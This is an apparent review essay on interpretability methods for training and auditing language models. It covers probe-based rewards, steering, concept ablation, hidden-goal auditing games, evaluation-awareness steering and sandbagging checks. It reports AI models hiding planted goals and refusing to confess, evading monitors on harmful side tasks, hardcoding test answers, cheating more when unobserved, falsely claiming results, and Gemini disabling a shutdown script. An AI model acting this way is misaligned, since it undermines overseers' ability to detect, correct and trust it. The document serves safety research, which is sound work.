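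One probe finds the factual claims in an answer, and another estimates whether each claim is false. When a claim looks false, Gemma keeps, retracts or corrects it in a separate context. Two more probes, one for retractions and one for corrections, then score the result. The reward is this score multiplied by Gemma's own ratings of whether the text is legible and on topic. Training raises the probes' score instead of lowering it because they detect something desirable, but otherwise this is a detached score on a frozen copy. Computing the rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for checking everything with the strong model.

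The complete system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original Gemma, but most of this came from using the probes while the model was answering. Only 10 of the 58 points came from the trained model making fewer false claims by itself. Another 35 came from inserting corrections into the answer as Gemma wrote it, which made the rest of the answer more accurate, and 13 came from the corrections themselves. These figures depend on picking the best of 32 attempted corrections. With the same monitoring probes and inserted corrections, the untrained model produced about 31% fewer hallucinations. Training helped without making the model say less, since answers without insertions contained about 63 claims both before and after training.

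Prasad and colleagues ran the reward probes on a frozen copy of the model to guard against evasion. To test whether the probes still worked on the trained model, they used them to pick the best of 32 corrections, applying them to either the frozen copy or the trained model. The success rates were almost the same. This is encouraging, but it comes from a single run and tests whether a probe can rank attempted corrections, which is easier than catching a model that hides something. Prasad and colleagues conclude that learning to correct claims was easier for the model than evading the probe, and say that this could change with more training.

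Prasad, Fel and their colleagues work at Goodfire, an interpretability company that develops the methods they evaluate. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* says that the company's goal is to guide training with interpretability, and that the frozen-copy reward held up over billions of tokens. The company therefore has an interest in finding that such training is safe for monitors. That doesn't make the results wrong, but replications by outsiders would be valuable.

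### Explaining a concept away

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, also from Goodfire, published a theory in June 2026 that connects several of these methods. Post-training usually maximizes a reward r while penalizing distance from the starting model π₀, with a weight β. The best possible model then gives each reply y a probability

π*(y) ∝ π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β)

Suppose r is the sum of a reward for helpfulness and an unintended reward for flattery. The exponential splits into a factor for each, so subtracting an accurate flattery score from r cancels the flattery factor and leaves the helpfulness factor. If β is 1 and flattery adds 1 to the reward, training multiplies the odds of a flattering reply by 2.7. Subtracting an accurate score leaves the odds unchanged. If the score captures only half of the flattery reward, the odds still rise by a factor of 1.6.

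Bhalla and colleagues call this explaining the concept away, and argue that other methods do the same thing at different points. Data filtering removes the examples that reward flattery. Inoculation prompting tells the model to flatter during training and drops the instruction afterwards, so training puts less pressure on the model to learn flattery as a general habit. Steering has a similar effect by changing the activations.

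They tested all four on Llama 3.1 8B by planting traits in 5% of the prompts at two stages of training. The traits included cheerfulness, overconfidence and a habit of mentioning goblins. All four reduced the traits, though filtering out individual tokens worked less well for diffuse traits like cheerfulness. This was a fairly easy test, because the researchers knew exactly what they had planted and could build a direction for it from clean examples.

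### Preventative steering

In the steering version, engineers stop a model from acquiring a trait by pushing its activations *towards* that trait during training. They do this by adding a persona vector, which is a difference of means for a character trait, and they remove it before deployment. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that, with the push, the model no longer needs to shift in that direction to fit the data. If fitting the data requires a shift of 3 and the engineers have already added 3, the model learns no further shift in that direction. If they add 5, the model learns a shift of −2, so the deployed model may end up with less of the trait than it started with.

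Fel and colleagues show that if the score is a linear function of the activation, the constant push from preventative steering changes only the constant term that training learns. This changes how much of a trait the model has but not what its answers depend on. In the résumé example, preventative steering along the gender direction would shift every applicant's score by the same amount and leave the gap between men and women unchanged. Real models are not linear, but the example suggests that preventative steering works better for changing general tendencies than for enforcing rules about what a decision may depend on.

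In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) compared these methods in nine experiments. In each, the training data taught a wanted trait together with an unwanted one, such as answering in French while giving reckless advice. Of the existing methods, preventative steering and inoculation prompting offered the best trade-offs between learning the wanted trait and avoiding the unwanted one. Their own method did better on average, although the margin is uncertain. It replaces the steering vector with an adapter, a small set of added weights that they first train to produce the unwanted trait. They then freeze the adapter, attach it while the model learns the task, and discard it after training.

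Riché and colleagues also found that models trained with inoculation prompting often behaved well under ordinary prompts but misbehaved when a prompt resembled the training instruction. Even "You are not a malicious, evil assistant" could trigger the behaviour it ruled out. The basic adapter left no such triggers in three experiments, but a variant that kept more of the wanted trait left several. An automated auditor searched for further triggers in two of the experiments and found none in the adapter-trained models beyond those already in the original model, which the researchers call weak evidence. An auditor who knows that a developer used one of these methods should therefore ask for the training prompts and test variations on them.

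### Concept ablation and blocked gradients

Concept ablation fine-tuning does roughly the opposite of preventative steering. Engineers remove the unwanted concept from the activations during training, so the weights can't learn to use it, and stop removing it at deployment. According to Riché and colleagues, engineers find candidates for removal by comparing activations before and after ordinary fine-tuning and looking for the main directions of change, or for SAE features. A person or a language model then reads the text that activates each candidate most strongly and decides which candidates represent the unwanted concept.

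This is one of the few control methods that depend on legible units. It would have trouble with a direction that works but looks like formatting, because the reader would reject it. In the nine experiments, a version with a language model as the reader did worse on average than preventative steering. This may be partly because a layer got no ablation if none of its candidates looked relevant.

Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, argue that deleting a concept is too aggressive, since the model may need it for the task. They want to block only *new* reliance on it. Their method leaves the activations alone and removes one component from each weight gradient g:

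g ← g − ⟨g, P⟩P

P is a fixed pattern of weight change with unit length. Training can't strengthen this pattern, but it leaves in place whatever part of it the model already had. To find P, the researchers fine-tune the model once in the ordinary way, take the strongest component of the change in each weight matrix, and start again from the original model. Nobody has to label or name the concept. They assume that an unwanted trait shared by every example produces one strong, consistent change, while a varied task spreads its changes over many components.

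They tested this on emergent misalignment, where a model trained on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, starts giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects. They wanted to keep the coding behaviour without the wider misalignment. The task score is the percentage of code completions with a vulnerability, which was 39.9% before training.

| Method | Misaligned answers | Task score |
|---|---|---|
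| Ordinary fine-tuning | 4.0% | 93.9 |
| Concept ablation, main directions of change | 0.5% | 84.8 |
| Concept ablation, SAE features | 2.4% | 87.3 |
| Blocked gradient, labelled direction, 1 epoch | 0.6% | 78.8 |
| Blocked gradient, labelled direction, 2 epochs | 3.3% | 93.6 |
| Blocked gradient, unlabelled pattern, 2 epochs | 0.0% | 86.2 |
| Blocked gradient, unlabelled pattern, 3 epochs | 0.0% | 92.3 |

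The labelled direction was a difference of means between misaligned and aligned answers. It worked for one pass through the data, but misalignment returned in the second as the model came to represent it in other ways. This matches a prediction in Goodfire's essay that blocking a chosen gradient direction eventually fails if the data still reward the concept. The unlabelled pattern had not failed after three passes. It may cover the concept better, since it differs for every weight matrix, or three passes may be too few for it to fail. Zero misaligned answers out of 800 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.4%.

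The method did less well on other data. When Gilligan-Lee and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on financial advice from Reddit that had a right-wing slant, their method cut the political drift by more than half. They also report better financial answers than ordinary fine-tuning produced, but both kinds of training made the advice worse. The quality score fell from 1.69 out of 5 to 0.99 with their method and to 0.77 with ordinary fine-tuning.

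With the unlabelled method, a developer can suppress a trait without finding out what it was, and then has no description or labelled examples to give an auditor. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues suggest inspecting the components before blocking them, which would at least leave a record.

### Sycophancy that no single example shows

The sycophancy experiment by Fel and colleagues is a harder test because the unwanted trait is almost impossible to find in the data. It concerns direct preference optimization (DPO), a training stage that uses pairs of replies to the same prompt to make the model favour the preferred reply over the rejected one. Earlier in 2026, Blank and colleagues had found that this stage makes OLMo 3 much more sycophantic.

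The training set contains about 125,000 pairs. Qwen3-32B wrote the preferred replies and the smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected ones. A judge model labeled less than 1% of the examples sycophantic, and more of these were rejected replies than preferred ones, which should have taught OLMo to be less sycophantic. The likely explanation is that OLMo learns from the general difference between the two Qwen models. The larger one gives in more than ten times as often as the smaller one when users challenge it.

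A trait too faint to see in any single pair can still be clear across the whole set. If the pairs lean towards giving in by an average of only a fiftieth of a standard deviation, nobody could pick out the responsible examples, but the average over 125,000 pairs would be about seven standard errors from zero.

This makes filtering difficult. Fel and colleagues used their sycophancy direction to remove 30,000 pairs, about a quarter of the data, and sycophancy fell only slightly. Inoculation prompting and subtracting a sycophancy score from the reward did no better than lowering the learning rate, which reduces sycophancy only because the model learns less of everything.

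One reliance penalty worked much better. It penalized how far the model's preference for one reply over the other depended on the sycophancy direction, measured with Gradient × Input at a layer about halfway through the model. After DPO with this penalty, sycophancy was close to its earlier level, and the average score on six benchmarks was about as high as after ordinary DPO. Preventative steering with the same direction came second. Other reliance penalties, including the one that swaps coordinates between examples, failed, so the result doesn't show that reliance penalties work in general.

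The same penalty worked on OLMo 2 13B and OLMo 3 32B, with λ between 0.1 and 1. The result for the largest model is the least certain because DPO without the penalty made it less sycophantic than the others, so there was a smaller increase to prevent.

Fel and colleagues also located much of the change within the 7B model. They copied five neighbouring layers from the penalized model into the ordinary DPO model, and this alone produced about three quarters of the reduction in sycophancy, with almost no effect on benchmarks. The layers that mattered were those leading up to the penalty. An auditor with both versions could use the same method to find where such training acted, but a developer who applies the penalty from the start may never produce the ordinary version.

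Steering with this direction worked, and a penalty based on it kept sycophancy from growing during training. Neither required anyone to be able to interpret the direction. Its automatic labels mostly described formatting, and even on replies that the judge had marked as sycophantic, the tokens on which it activated most strongly looked like those for random directions. This is the clearest case found so far of a direction that is useful for control but not legible.

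Readable features can still reveal something about such data. Bhalla and colleagues used clusters of SAE features to search Dolci, the collection that the OLMo pairs come from, for differences between preferred and rejected replies to particular kinds of prompt. They predicted, among other things, that DPO would make a model more sycophantic about speculative physics, and a Llama model trained on the data did become so. This narrow effect doesn't explain the general increase in sycophancy, but they found it without having to name the concept in advance.

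### Whether the sycophancy probe still worked

Fel and colleagues checked whether sycophancy was still detectable in the 7B model after training with the penalty. The AUROC of the original direction fell from 0.981 to 0.931, meaning it ranked a random sycophantic reply below a random firm one about 7% of the time, up from 2%. A refitted linear probe separated the two kinds of reply perfectly throughout training. The model's representation of sycophancy had partly moved away from the original direction, but a developer with labelled examples could easily find it again.

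The test was easy, though. Its replies came from ten fixed templates, five that give in ("Sorry, my previous answer was incorrect") and five that hold firm ("I stand by my answer"). The test used new questions but kept the same reply wording, so a refitted probe could get a perfect score by recognizing the phrases. The figures also come from a single training run. They show that the model could still represent the difference between apologizing and standing firm despite the penalty. A harder test would use replies in which the model gives in without apologizing, for example by presenting the user's wrong answer as its own conclusion.

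## What hidden-goal audits gain from readings and from handles

Fel and colleagues could train a new sycophancy probe because they knew what they were looking for and had labelled examples of it. An auditor searching for a hidden goal doesn't know what the goal is, so has no labelled examples to train on. How much this auditor loses when internals become harder to read depends on how much reading them helps audits now. Researchers have tested this by planting goals in models and asking people or AI agents to find them. Reading internals has helped in some cases, but prompting the model or searching its training data has usually worked as well or better.

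### A planted goal and four teams

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a game in which one group of researchers gave a model a hidden goal and four teams tried to find it. The goal was to get high scores from reward models, which rate a model's replies during training. The researchers made up 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as giving high scores to any recipe that includes chocolate. They used invented documents to teach Claude 3.5 Haiku about all 52, then trained it to exploit 47 of them.

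The researchers held back the other five errors as a test. The errors have nothing in common except that reward models supposedly score them highly, so a model that had learned only 47 separate habits should not exploit the held-back ones. The trained model did exploit errors it hadn't been trained on, which suggests that it had learned the general goal. The researchers also trained it never to admit this goal.

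Each team first investigated freely. The organizers then told the team about one of the 52 behaviours and asked for its cause and a list of other behaviours with the same cause. Three teams succeeded by finding the small part of the training data that described the reward-model errors. They could then read the list there or ask the model for it. The fourth team had no access to the training data and failed. The teams also had different levels of access to the model, so four results aren't enough to tell how much each kind of access helped, and Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from the comparison.

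The best team needed one researcher for 90 minutes and used a sparse autoencoder. The researcher gave the model the sentence "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors" and looked through the features it activated. For each feature, the researcher could read the training passages that activated it most. For one feature, these included passages about reward-model errors.

The researchers also put the same sentence into a semantic search, which ranks documents by how close their meaning is to a query, and it found the incriminating documents just as well. Both methods may have worked simply because the sentence and the documents were about AI systems behaving badly. So the first method may not be a way to extract hidden knowledge from the model, although it initially looked like one.

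In a second test, the SAE did better than the search. When the model put chocolate in an omelette recipe, searching the training data for similar text found only other recipes. The SAE features active while the model wrote the recipe included some for cooking and some for reward-model errors. The researchers switched these last features on and off and concluded that they were causing the model to add chocolate.

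The auditor in this example needs both the reading and the handle. The text where the features were active suggests an explanation, and the intervention shows that the features matter for this recipe. A direction that controlled chocolate but had no readable description would have let the auditor remove the chocolate without learning anything about reward models or the other 51 behaviours.

The game also favoured readable features, because a small set of documents explained everything the model did wrong. Anthropic notes that real audits may not have such documents to find.

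### Fifty-six models and an automated auditor

Human teams can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent as the auditor instead, so they could repeat the game thousands of times. They trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. They taught each behaviour in two ways, with example conversations or with documents describing it. They then trained the models not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method, which produced 56 models in total.

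The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model, and in most runs it also had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None (chat only) | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's turn, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | 51.6% |
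| Summaries from Petri, an automated auditing tool | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

The three best tools need no access to internals. They get the model to continue plain text outside the chat format, to write the user's next message, or to continue a reply that the tool has begun. A helper model writes many varied prompts for these techniques and returns all the results. When the agent had to write the prompts itself, the same techniques worked no better than chatting. The advantage over tools that use internals may therefore come partly from the varied prompts, since most of the tools that use internals analysed the same 50 generic prompts for every model.

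The five tools that use internals helped with some models and not others. On models trained with documents and the weaker training against confessing, they averaged 46.9%, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. Honesty steering lowered that average because it was 11 points worse than chat. The other four averaged about 51%, or 11 points better than chat. On models with the stronger training against confessing, the five tools averaged between 3 and 4 points worse than chat.

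The two best tools of this kind were activation oracles and a steering vector. Activation oracles, which are models that answer questions about activations in plain language, provided a reading. The steering vector, built from reply openings that tend to make models confess, was a handle. Each tool beat chatting with the model on 8 of the 14 behaviours, whereas SAEs added little for any type of model.

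This was a weak test of SAEs, though. Goodfire trained the SAE on the ordinary Llama model, before Sheshadri and colleagues planted the behaviours, so it could lack features for anything the model learned later. The agent also received a filtered list of features, whereas the researcher in the 2025 game could choose prompts and follow up on the results.

SAEs helped most clearly with a model that was sceptical of AI regulation. The agent identified this scepticism in 1 of 16 runs by chatting and in 8 of 16 with the SAE, because features about AI governance and criticism of government led it to ask about AI policy. But it succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles and in 15 with each of two tools that used a helper model. This model was also one of the 12 on which Sheshadri and colleagues had developed their tools, so the result may somewhat overstate how well all of them work.

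Sometimes the tools found the right evidence and the agent didn't use it. One model wrote programs that contained the expected test answers instead of solving the problem. The SAE found a feature for the input and output formats of programming contests, a good clue, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. It also failed to use evidence from other tools. In two thirds of the runs where plain text completion was available, the agent never tried it. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap, and a more capable agent would probably narrow it. Their results are better evidence about what this agent gained from each tool than about what the tools can reveal.

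### Do readings add anything to the transcript?

*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether readings help an auditor explain behaviour that is already visible. Their system, CHIVE, collects 30 replies to each prompt and looks for unexpected behaviour. An agent then edits the prompt in several ways and measures how often the behaviour still occurs. In one case, Google's Gemma made an error in code for generating random numbers. If misleading parameter names caused the error, renaming them should prevent it, and CHIVE can check this by running the edited prompt.

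The tools can be tested against the results of these experiments. A predictor model, usually Claude Opus 4.8, read the original transcript and a proposed edit, then estimated the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. Some predictors could also make five calls to a tool that reads the activations. The tools were activation oracles, natural language autoencoders (which turn activations into text) and SAEs.

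None of the tools improved on reading the transcript alone. This held for two target models and three families of predictor, even though Karvonen and colleagues tried hard to get the predictors to use the tools better. In the Gemma case, a reading helped because it described the model as generating an integer "between min and max", which pointed to the parameter names. But other readings missed the relevant information or misled the predictor, which cancelled out the gains.

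A common reason, Karvonen and colleagues found, was that the readings usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never that one caused the other. The transcript usually showed both already, so the readings gave the predictor little new information.

The result is weaker evidence about hidden goals, because the behaviours were mostly simple and visible in the replies. The tools were also read-only, so CHIVE's predictors couldn't switch features on and off. That switching provided the causal evidence in the omelette example. The study is good evidence that an auditor shouldn't infer causes from readings alone, but it doesn't test whether readings can reveal something absent from the transcript.

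The transcript may also become less informative. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 includes a test where the model must complete a harmful side task without alerting a monitor that reads everything it writes. It succeeded in about 13% of attempts when it could reason at length and 22% when it couldn't. One likely reason is that shorter reasoning gives the monitor less evidence. If future models do more without writing it down, the transcript will be a weaker baseline to compare readings against.

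### Readings in a pre-release audit

Anthropic used natural language autoencoders in its audit of Mythos 5.1, which it released in September 2026. An investigating model looked for differences between the autoencoders' readings and what Mythos 5.1 had written. It worked on transcripts that Anthropic's behavioural monitoring had already flagged, mostly from an early version of Mythos 5.1. The readings could therefore help explain suspicious transcripts, but they couldn't reveal misbehaviour in transcripts that the monitoring hadn't flagged.

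In one coding session, the model wrote that a new version of a game opponent "wins decisively" in its runs, although it had no way to run code. A careful reader could already tell from this that the claim was false. The readings described the model as inventing the experiment, which adds evidence that it represented the claim as false and was not simply confused.

In another case, the model behaved well over many simulated months of talking to a user who had become dependent on it. Neither side mentioned graders, but Anthropic found that the readings repeatedly described the conversation as an exercise to be scored. The readings can't show whether the model would have behaved worse with a real user.

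### Steering against awareness of being tested

To check whether a model behaves differently because it thinks it is being tested, auditors can find a direction for test awareness, suppress it and see whether the behaviour changes. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed* tests this method in a case where the right answer was known. The researchers trained a model to add type hints, which are notes on what kind of data a function expects, to Python code during evaluation but not in deployment. A steering vector then made the model act during evaluation as if it were deployed.

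Anthropic has used steering of this kind in several pre-release audits. One, in 2025, was of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had become increasingly aware of evaluations during training, according to *Tim Hua's Shortform*. In the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, steering against test awareness led to "modest increases in certain forms of misaligned behavior", mainly cooperation with misuse and harmful instructions, according to the system card quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*. *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* (Yalvaçer) describes a similar pattern in Mythos Preview in April 2026. In Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic found a slightly larger effect on deception and on leaving out important information, but still considered it modest.

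Anthropic offers two explanations for the Opus 4.6 result. The model may be more willing to help with misuse when it doesn't suspect a test, in which case ordinary evaluations overstate its safety. Or suspecting a test may be part of how it recognizes misuse, in which case it would also suspect a test, and refuse, when a real user tried something similar. Steering on test scenarios can't separate these explanations, because suppressing awareness would increase cooperation under either one. An auditor could instead measure the awareness direction on real misuse attempts from deployment. If it is just as active there, the second explanation becomes more likely.

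The steering also reduced Opus 4.6's written mentions of being tested more than it reduced its unspoken awareness. The modest change in behaviour could therefore understate the effect of removing that awareness completely.

More seriously, the change may have nothing to do with awareness. A team at the UK AI Security Institute repeated Anthropic's method on another model, GLM-5, in a scenario where the model could resort to blackmail. gentic.news reports that control vectors unrelated to test awareness changed the model's behaviour as much as the vectors meant to suppress that awareness. Without these controls, the team could easily have attributed the whole change to test awareness. The team also tested mathematics and tool use to check that steering had not broken the model.

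A single control vector is not enough. A vector whose effect has nothing to do with its meaning will still beat one unrelated vector half the time, but it will beat all 19 of a larger set only one time in 20. The controls should be as strong as the vector being tested, and it helps to build them the same way, from unrelated contrasts. Random directions are an easier test because the later layers may mostly ignore them.

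Even when a vector beats such controls, its effect may not be specific to the concept it is labeled with. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) reports that steering OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20b with features related to scheming raised the model's awareness of evaluations, but features related to sycophancy raised it by a similar amount. An auditor who tried only the scheming features might have concluded that scheming models are especially aware of evaluations.

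These results may not carry over from one model to another. In *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*, steering test awareness in several open models changed their safety-related behaviour by different amounts and in different directions. The GLM-5 result therefore doesn't show that Anthropic's effects were spurious, but it does mean each audit needs its own controls.

### Newer models and a simpler intervention

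The question has become more pressing with Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026. Anthropic again used a model with interpretability tools to review audit transcripts, and a judge scored how far test awareness had shaped a substantive choice. The score was 6 or more out of 10 in 43% of transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the system card gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of test awareness's effect on the model's behaviour.

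The 43% doesn't fill that gap. The judge can give a 6 only if it decides that the readings connect the awareness to something the model did, and readings didn't improve that kind of causal judgement in CHIVE. Anthropic would need an intervention to find out whether the model would have acted differently without that awareness.

Auditors can also intervene through the prompt, without using internals. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a coding task that tempts models to cheat, telling the model that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2, the general-release version of the same model, cheated in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. For Fable 5.1, the line made little difference (57% and 53%). This was a quick test in a single environment, but it gives a direct estimate of how much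 being told about a test affects cheating there.

Prompts also worked better than steering vectors in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026). The model outputs a marker that depends strongly on whether the prompt looks like an evaluation. Stating that the scenario was not an evaluation brought the marker's frequency close to zero, while steering vectors had less effect. But telling the model that it was in deployment worked much less well, perhaps because a deployed model can still be under evaluation. A more suspicious model might ignore such statements, and steering could then become more useful because it doesn't require the model to believe the auditor.

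### What a handle can show without an explanation

A handle gives the strongest evidence when the result is something the model could not do by accident. Suppose a model fails a set of difficult chemistry problems, and the auditor suspects that it is sandbagging, or hiding its ability. If the model solves them once a steering vector is applied, the auditor can conclude that it already had the ability without knowing what the vector represents, because a single vector of a few thousand numbers can hardly contain the answers to all the problems.

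Steering may be worth more in audits for sandbagging than in most others. Sheshadri and colleagues cite an earlier auditing game in which prompting alone was not enough to identify sandbagging models. Anthropic checked Mythos 5.1 for sandbagging by reading 800 transcripts from capability tests, and found no signs of it that would have affected the results. Steering could provide a separate check, though if it didn't improve the scores, that wouldn't prove the model had been trying.

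Confessions are much weaker evidence. In AuditBench, honesty steering often made models admit to misalignment they didn't have. The agent noticed that the steered and ordinary replies differed and spent its limited budget on false leads, which helps explain why it did worse with this tool than with none.

A confession produced by steering can be weak evidence of a hidden goal. Suppose one model in ten has a hidden goal, and steering produces a confession from 60% of those models and 40% of the rest. Out of 100 models, 6 confess truthfully and 36 falsely, so only one confession in seven is true. An auditor can estimate the rate of false confessions by steering a similar model that doesn't have the goal, such as a version from before the suspicious training. A confession is also more useful if it contains details the auditor can check on the unsteered model, such as which reward-model errors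 the model exploits.

Steering can also change behaviour through a side effect. *Section 4b*, a summary of part of the system card, reports that in Anthropic's experiments on Mythos Preview, vectors for positive emotions made the model deliberate less and take more destructive actions. An auditor who saw only the destructive actions might think steering had revealed a hidden tendency, when the model may just have been deliberating less.

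*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) treats steering itself as a possible cause of misalignment. It also cites earlier findings that a steering vector can have the intended effect on some inputs but a weaker or even opposite effect on others. One precaution is to test the vector on behaviour it isn't supposed to affect. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) does this by steering models along traits such as openness and measuring how often attempts to bypass their safety training succeed.

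### Which audit jobs would suffer

Discovery depends on legible units more than the other three audit jobs do, but there is little evidence that they help. The main evidence is the SAE result in the 2025 game, where a text search from the same starting point did equally well, and a few behaviours in AuditBench. Comparing two versions of a model looks more promising. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a study in which an agent that compared activations before and after fine-tuning inferred the subject of the training data more accurately than agents that could only prompt the model. However, narrow fine-tuning may leave unusually clear traces.

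The omelette example best supports combining a readable feature with an intervention to confirm a suspicion. CHIVE suggests that readings alone are weak evidence of causes. An auditor who lost the readable features could still intervene, but would find it harder to say what the intervention had changed.

The auditing games provide almost no evidence about monitoring. That evidence comes from probes, such as the one that could still tell apologies from firm replies after Fel and colleagues had penalized sycophancy. Handles have had mixed results in eliciting behaviour. The vector built from confession openings helped with some models, honesty steering did harm, and well-designed prompts did better than both.

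By these measures, an auditor who lost access to readable internals today would usually lose less than one who lost the training data or a good set of prompts. But the alternatives also fail on the hardest models, which in AuditBench were those that had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training against confessing. No tool improved on chatting by more than 2.1 points on those models, so an auditor can't count on prompts to replace lost readings.

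None of these studies used models that developers had trained through their internals. The 2025 game and AuditBench used training on documents and replies to plant goals and discourage confessions, and CHIVE examined behaviour that nobody had planted. The studies therefore measure how much readings and handles help before a model is trained through its internals, and they don't show how much of that help would remain afterwards.

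A direct test would start with two copies of a model that have the same hidden behaviour and confess to it equally rarely. Researchers would train one copy with a penalty on its internal representations, then give auditors the same tools for both. Results from AuditBench already give a reason to run this test. On models trained with documents, the tools that use internals did 6.7 points better than chatting when the training against confessing was weaker, but 3.5 points worse when it was stronger, even though that training targeted only the models' replies. Part of the drop may be due to tuning, because Sheshadri and colleagues developed the tools on models with the weaker training.

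## Usefulness, understanding and tools kept out of training

The auditing games test whether a tool helps somebody find a planted goal. Interpretability researchers disagree about how much such results should determine what they work on. Some would rather aim for a full understanding of a model, even if that doesn't improve any score yet. Researchers also disagree about whether developers should ever train a model on readings of its internals, since an auditor may need the same readings later.

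### Proxy tasks and full understanding

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes pragmatic interpretability, which aims for measurable safety improvements, from ambitious interpretability, which aims for a complete account of how a model works. Google DeepMind's interpretability team publicly switched from the ambitious goal to the pragmatic one in December 2025. The team now starts with a problem that matters for safety and picks a proxy task, a related task that gives clear results on current models. It tries prompting, steering and probes on that task before anything more complicated.

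The team's experience with SAEs is part of the reason. The team spent much of 2024 on them, measuring progress by how accurately they reconstructed activations at a given sparsity, but couldn't tell how useful a given reduction in error was. It learned more from tasks with a clear outcome. For example, it had expected probes built from a few SAE features to work better on unfamiliar data than ordinary probes, but mostly they didn't.

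In another project, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The team investigated by reading the model's written reasoning and did not need to examine its activations. The reasoning suggested confusion about which instruction took priority, and the model always complied once the prompt said that shutdown came first.

Gao (2025), in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, argues for understanding model internals with an analogy from programming. Someone who debugs a program by printing a few values learns a little from each attempt and may form a misleading picture. A debugger, which shows the program's internal state, can reveal several wrong assumptions at once. Gao expects understanding to matter most when a model's outward behaviour can't settle what is going on, for instance when the model may be scheming.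 Understanding should also remain useful beyond current models, because someone who knows why a safety method works is more likely to notice when it is about to stop working.

The GLM-5 steering experiment shows how a measured change can mislead, because unrelated vectors had as much effect as the intended ones. The team discovered this with better experimental controls, without a complete explanation of the model. Many of the mistakes that worry Gao may have similarly simple remedies.

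### Models trained to be readable

The best evidence for the ambitious approach comes from training models for legibility instead of control. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on Python code while forcing most of their weights to be zero, leaving only about one in a thousand nonzero in the sparsest models. Each neuron has few connections as a result, which makes the model less likely to spread a concept over many neurons.

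The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string, and searched for the smallest circuit that could do each one. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models that predicted text equally well. The circuit for closing strings had nine connections. One neuron detects a quotation mark, another records whether it is single or double, and a later part of the model copies that record to the end of the string.

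They used another circuit to predict a failure. To decide whether a list needs one closing bracket or two, the model averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. In a long nested list, that average should become too small, and the model should write one closing bracket instead of two. The model made this error, and so did dense models of similar ability. Understanding one model revealed a weakness in others that nobody had tested for, which is the kind of benefit Gao promises.

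Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues think they are unlikely ever to reach the frontier. A year later, Barez and colleagues still say this kind of training takes a lot of resources and is hard to scale.

As an alternative that needs less compute, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between them. They changed the sparse model's record of the quotation mark and translated the change to the dense model, which became much more likely to write the other mark. The effect was weaker in a second test. They suggest building such a sparse copy for a narrow but important subject, such as deception. An auditor could then change the original model's activations and have an explanation of what was being changed. However, someone would have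 to choose the examples of deception, and the copy might not match the original model in other situations.

Circuits are also limited as a tool for discovery, because the search starts from a known task. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, instead asked whether single weights make sense across all the text a model handles. They removed one weight at a time and had a language model write a rule for where the removal mattered. They then restored the weight only where the rule applied. A good rule had to recover at least 75% of the lost performance, and restoring the weight only where the rule did not apply could recover no more than 25%. The rule also had to hold up on new text and apply to no more than half of it.

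About 15% of the nonzero weights sampled from the Python model passed. The fairest comparison is between a sparse and a dense model with the same architecture and training text: 9.6% passed in the sparse model and 1.5% in the dense one. Sparse training helps, but even in models built for legibility, most nonzero weights have no short explanation of this kind. The rules also describe only when a weight matters, not what it does.

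### Ruling out what nobody has found

Full understanding would be most valuable for ruling out deception, but that is also where it is hardest to achieve. A commenter on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* objects that no person can hold all the detail of a large model in mind. Looking up only the parts relevant to one question doesn't solve the problem, because another part of the model could override them and make the answer wrong. Finding a mechanism for deception would be strong evidence of it, but failing to find one is weak evidence of its absence unless the auditor knows how much of the model the tools cover. Current tools leave a lot out.

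For this reason, even some interpretability researchers don't expect interpretability to detect deceptive AI reliably. They would use it as one of several layers of defence. It is worth having if it catches some of what the other layers miss, even if it is no more accurate than they are.

Gao accepts that nobody has a watertight definition of full understanding, and reports that every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests available. Gao sees those scores as room for progress, but an auditor who needs an answer this year can't wait for ambitious interpretability to produce one.

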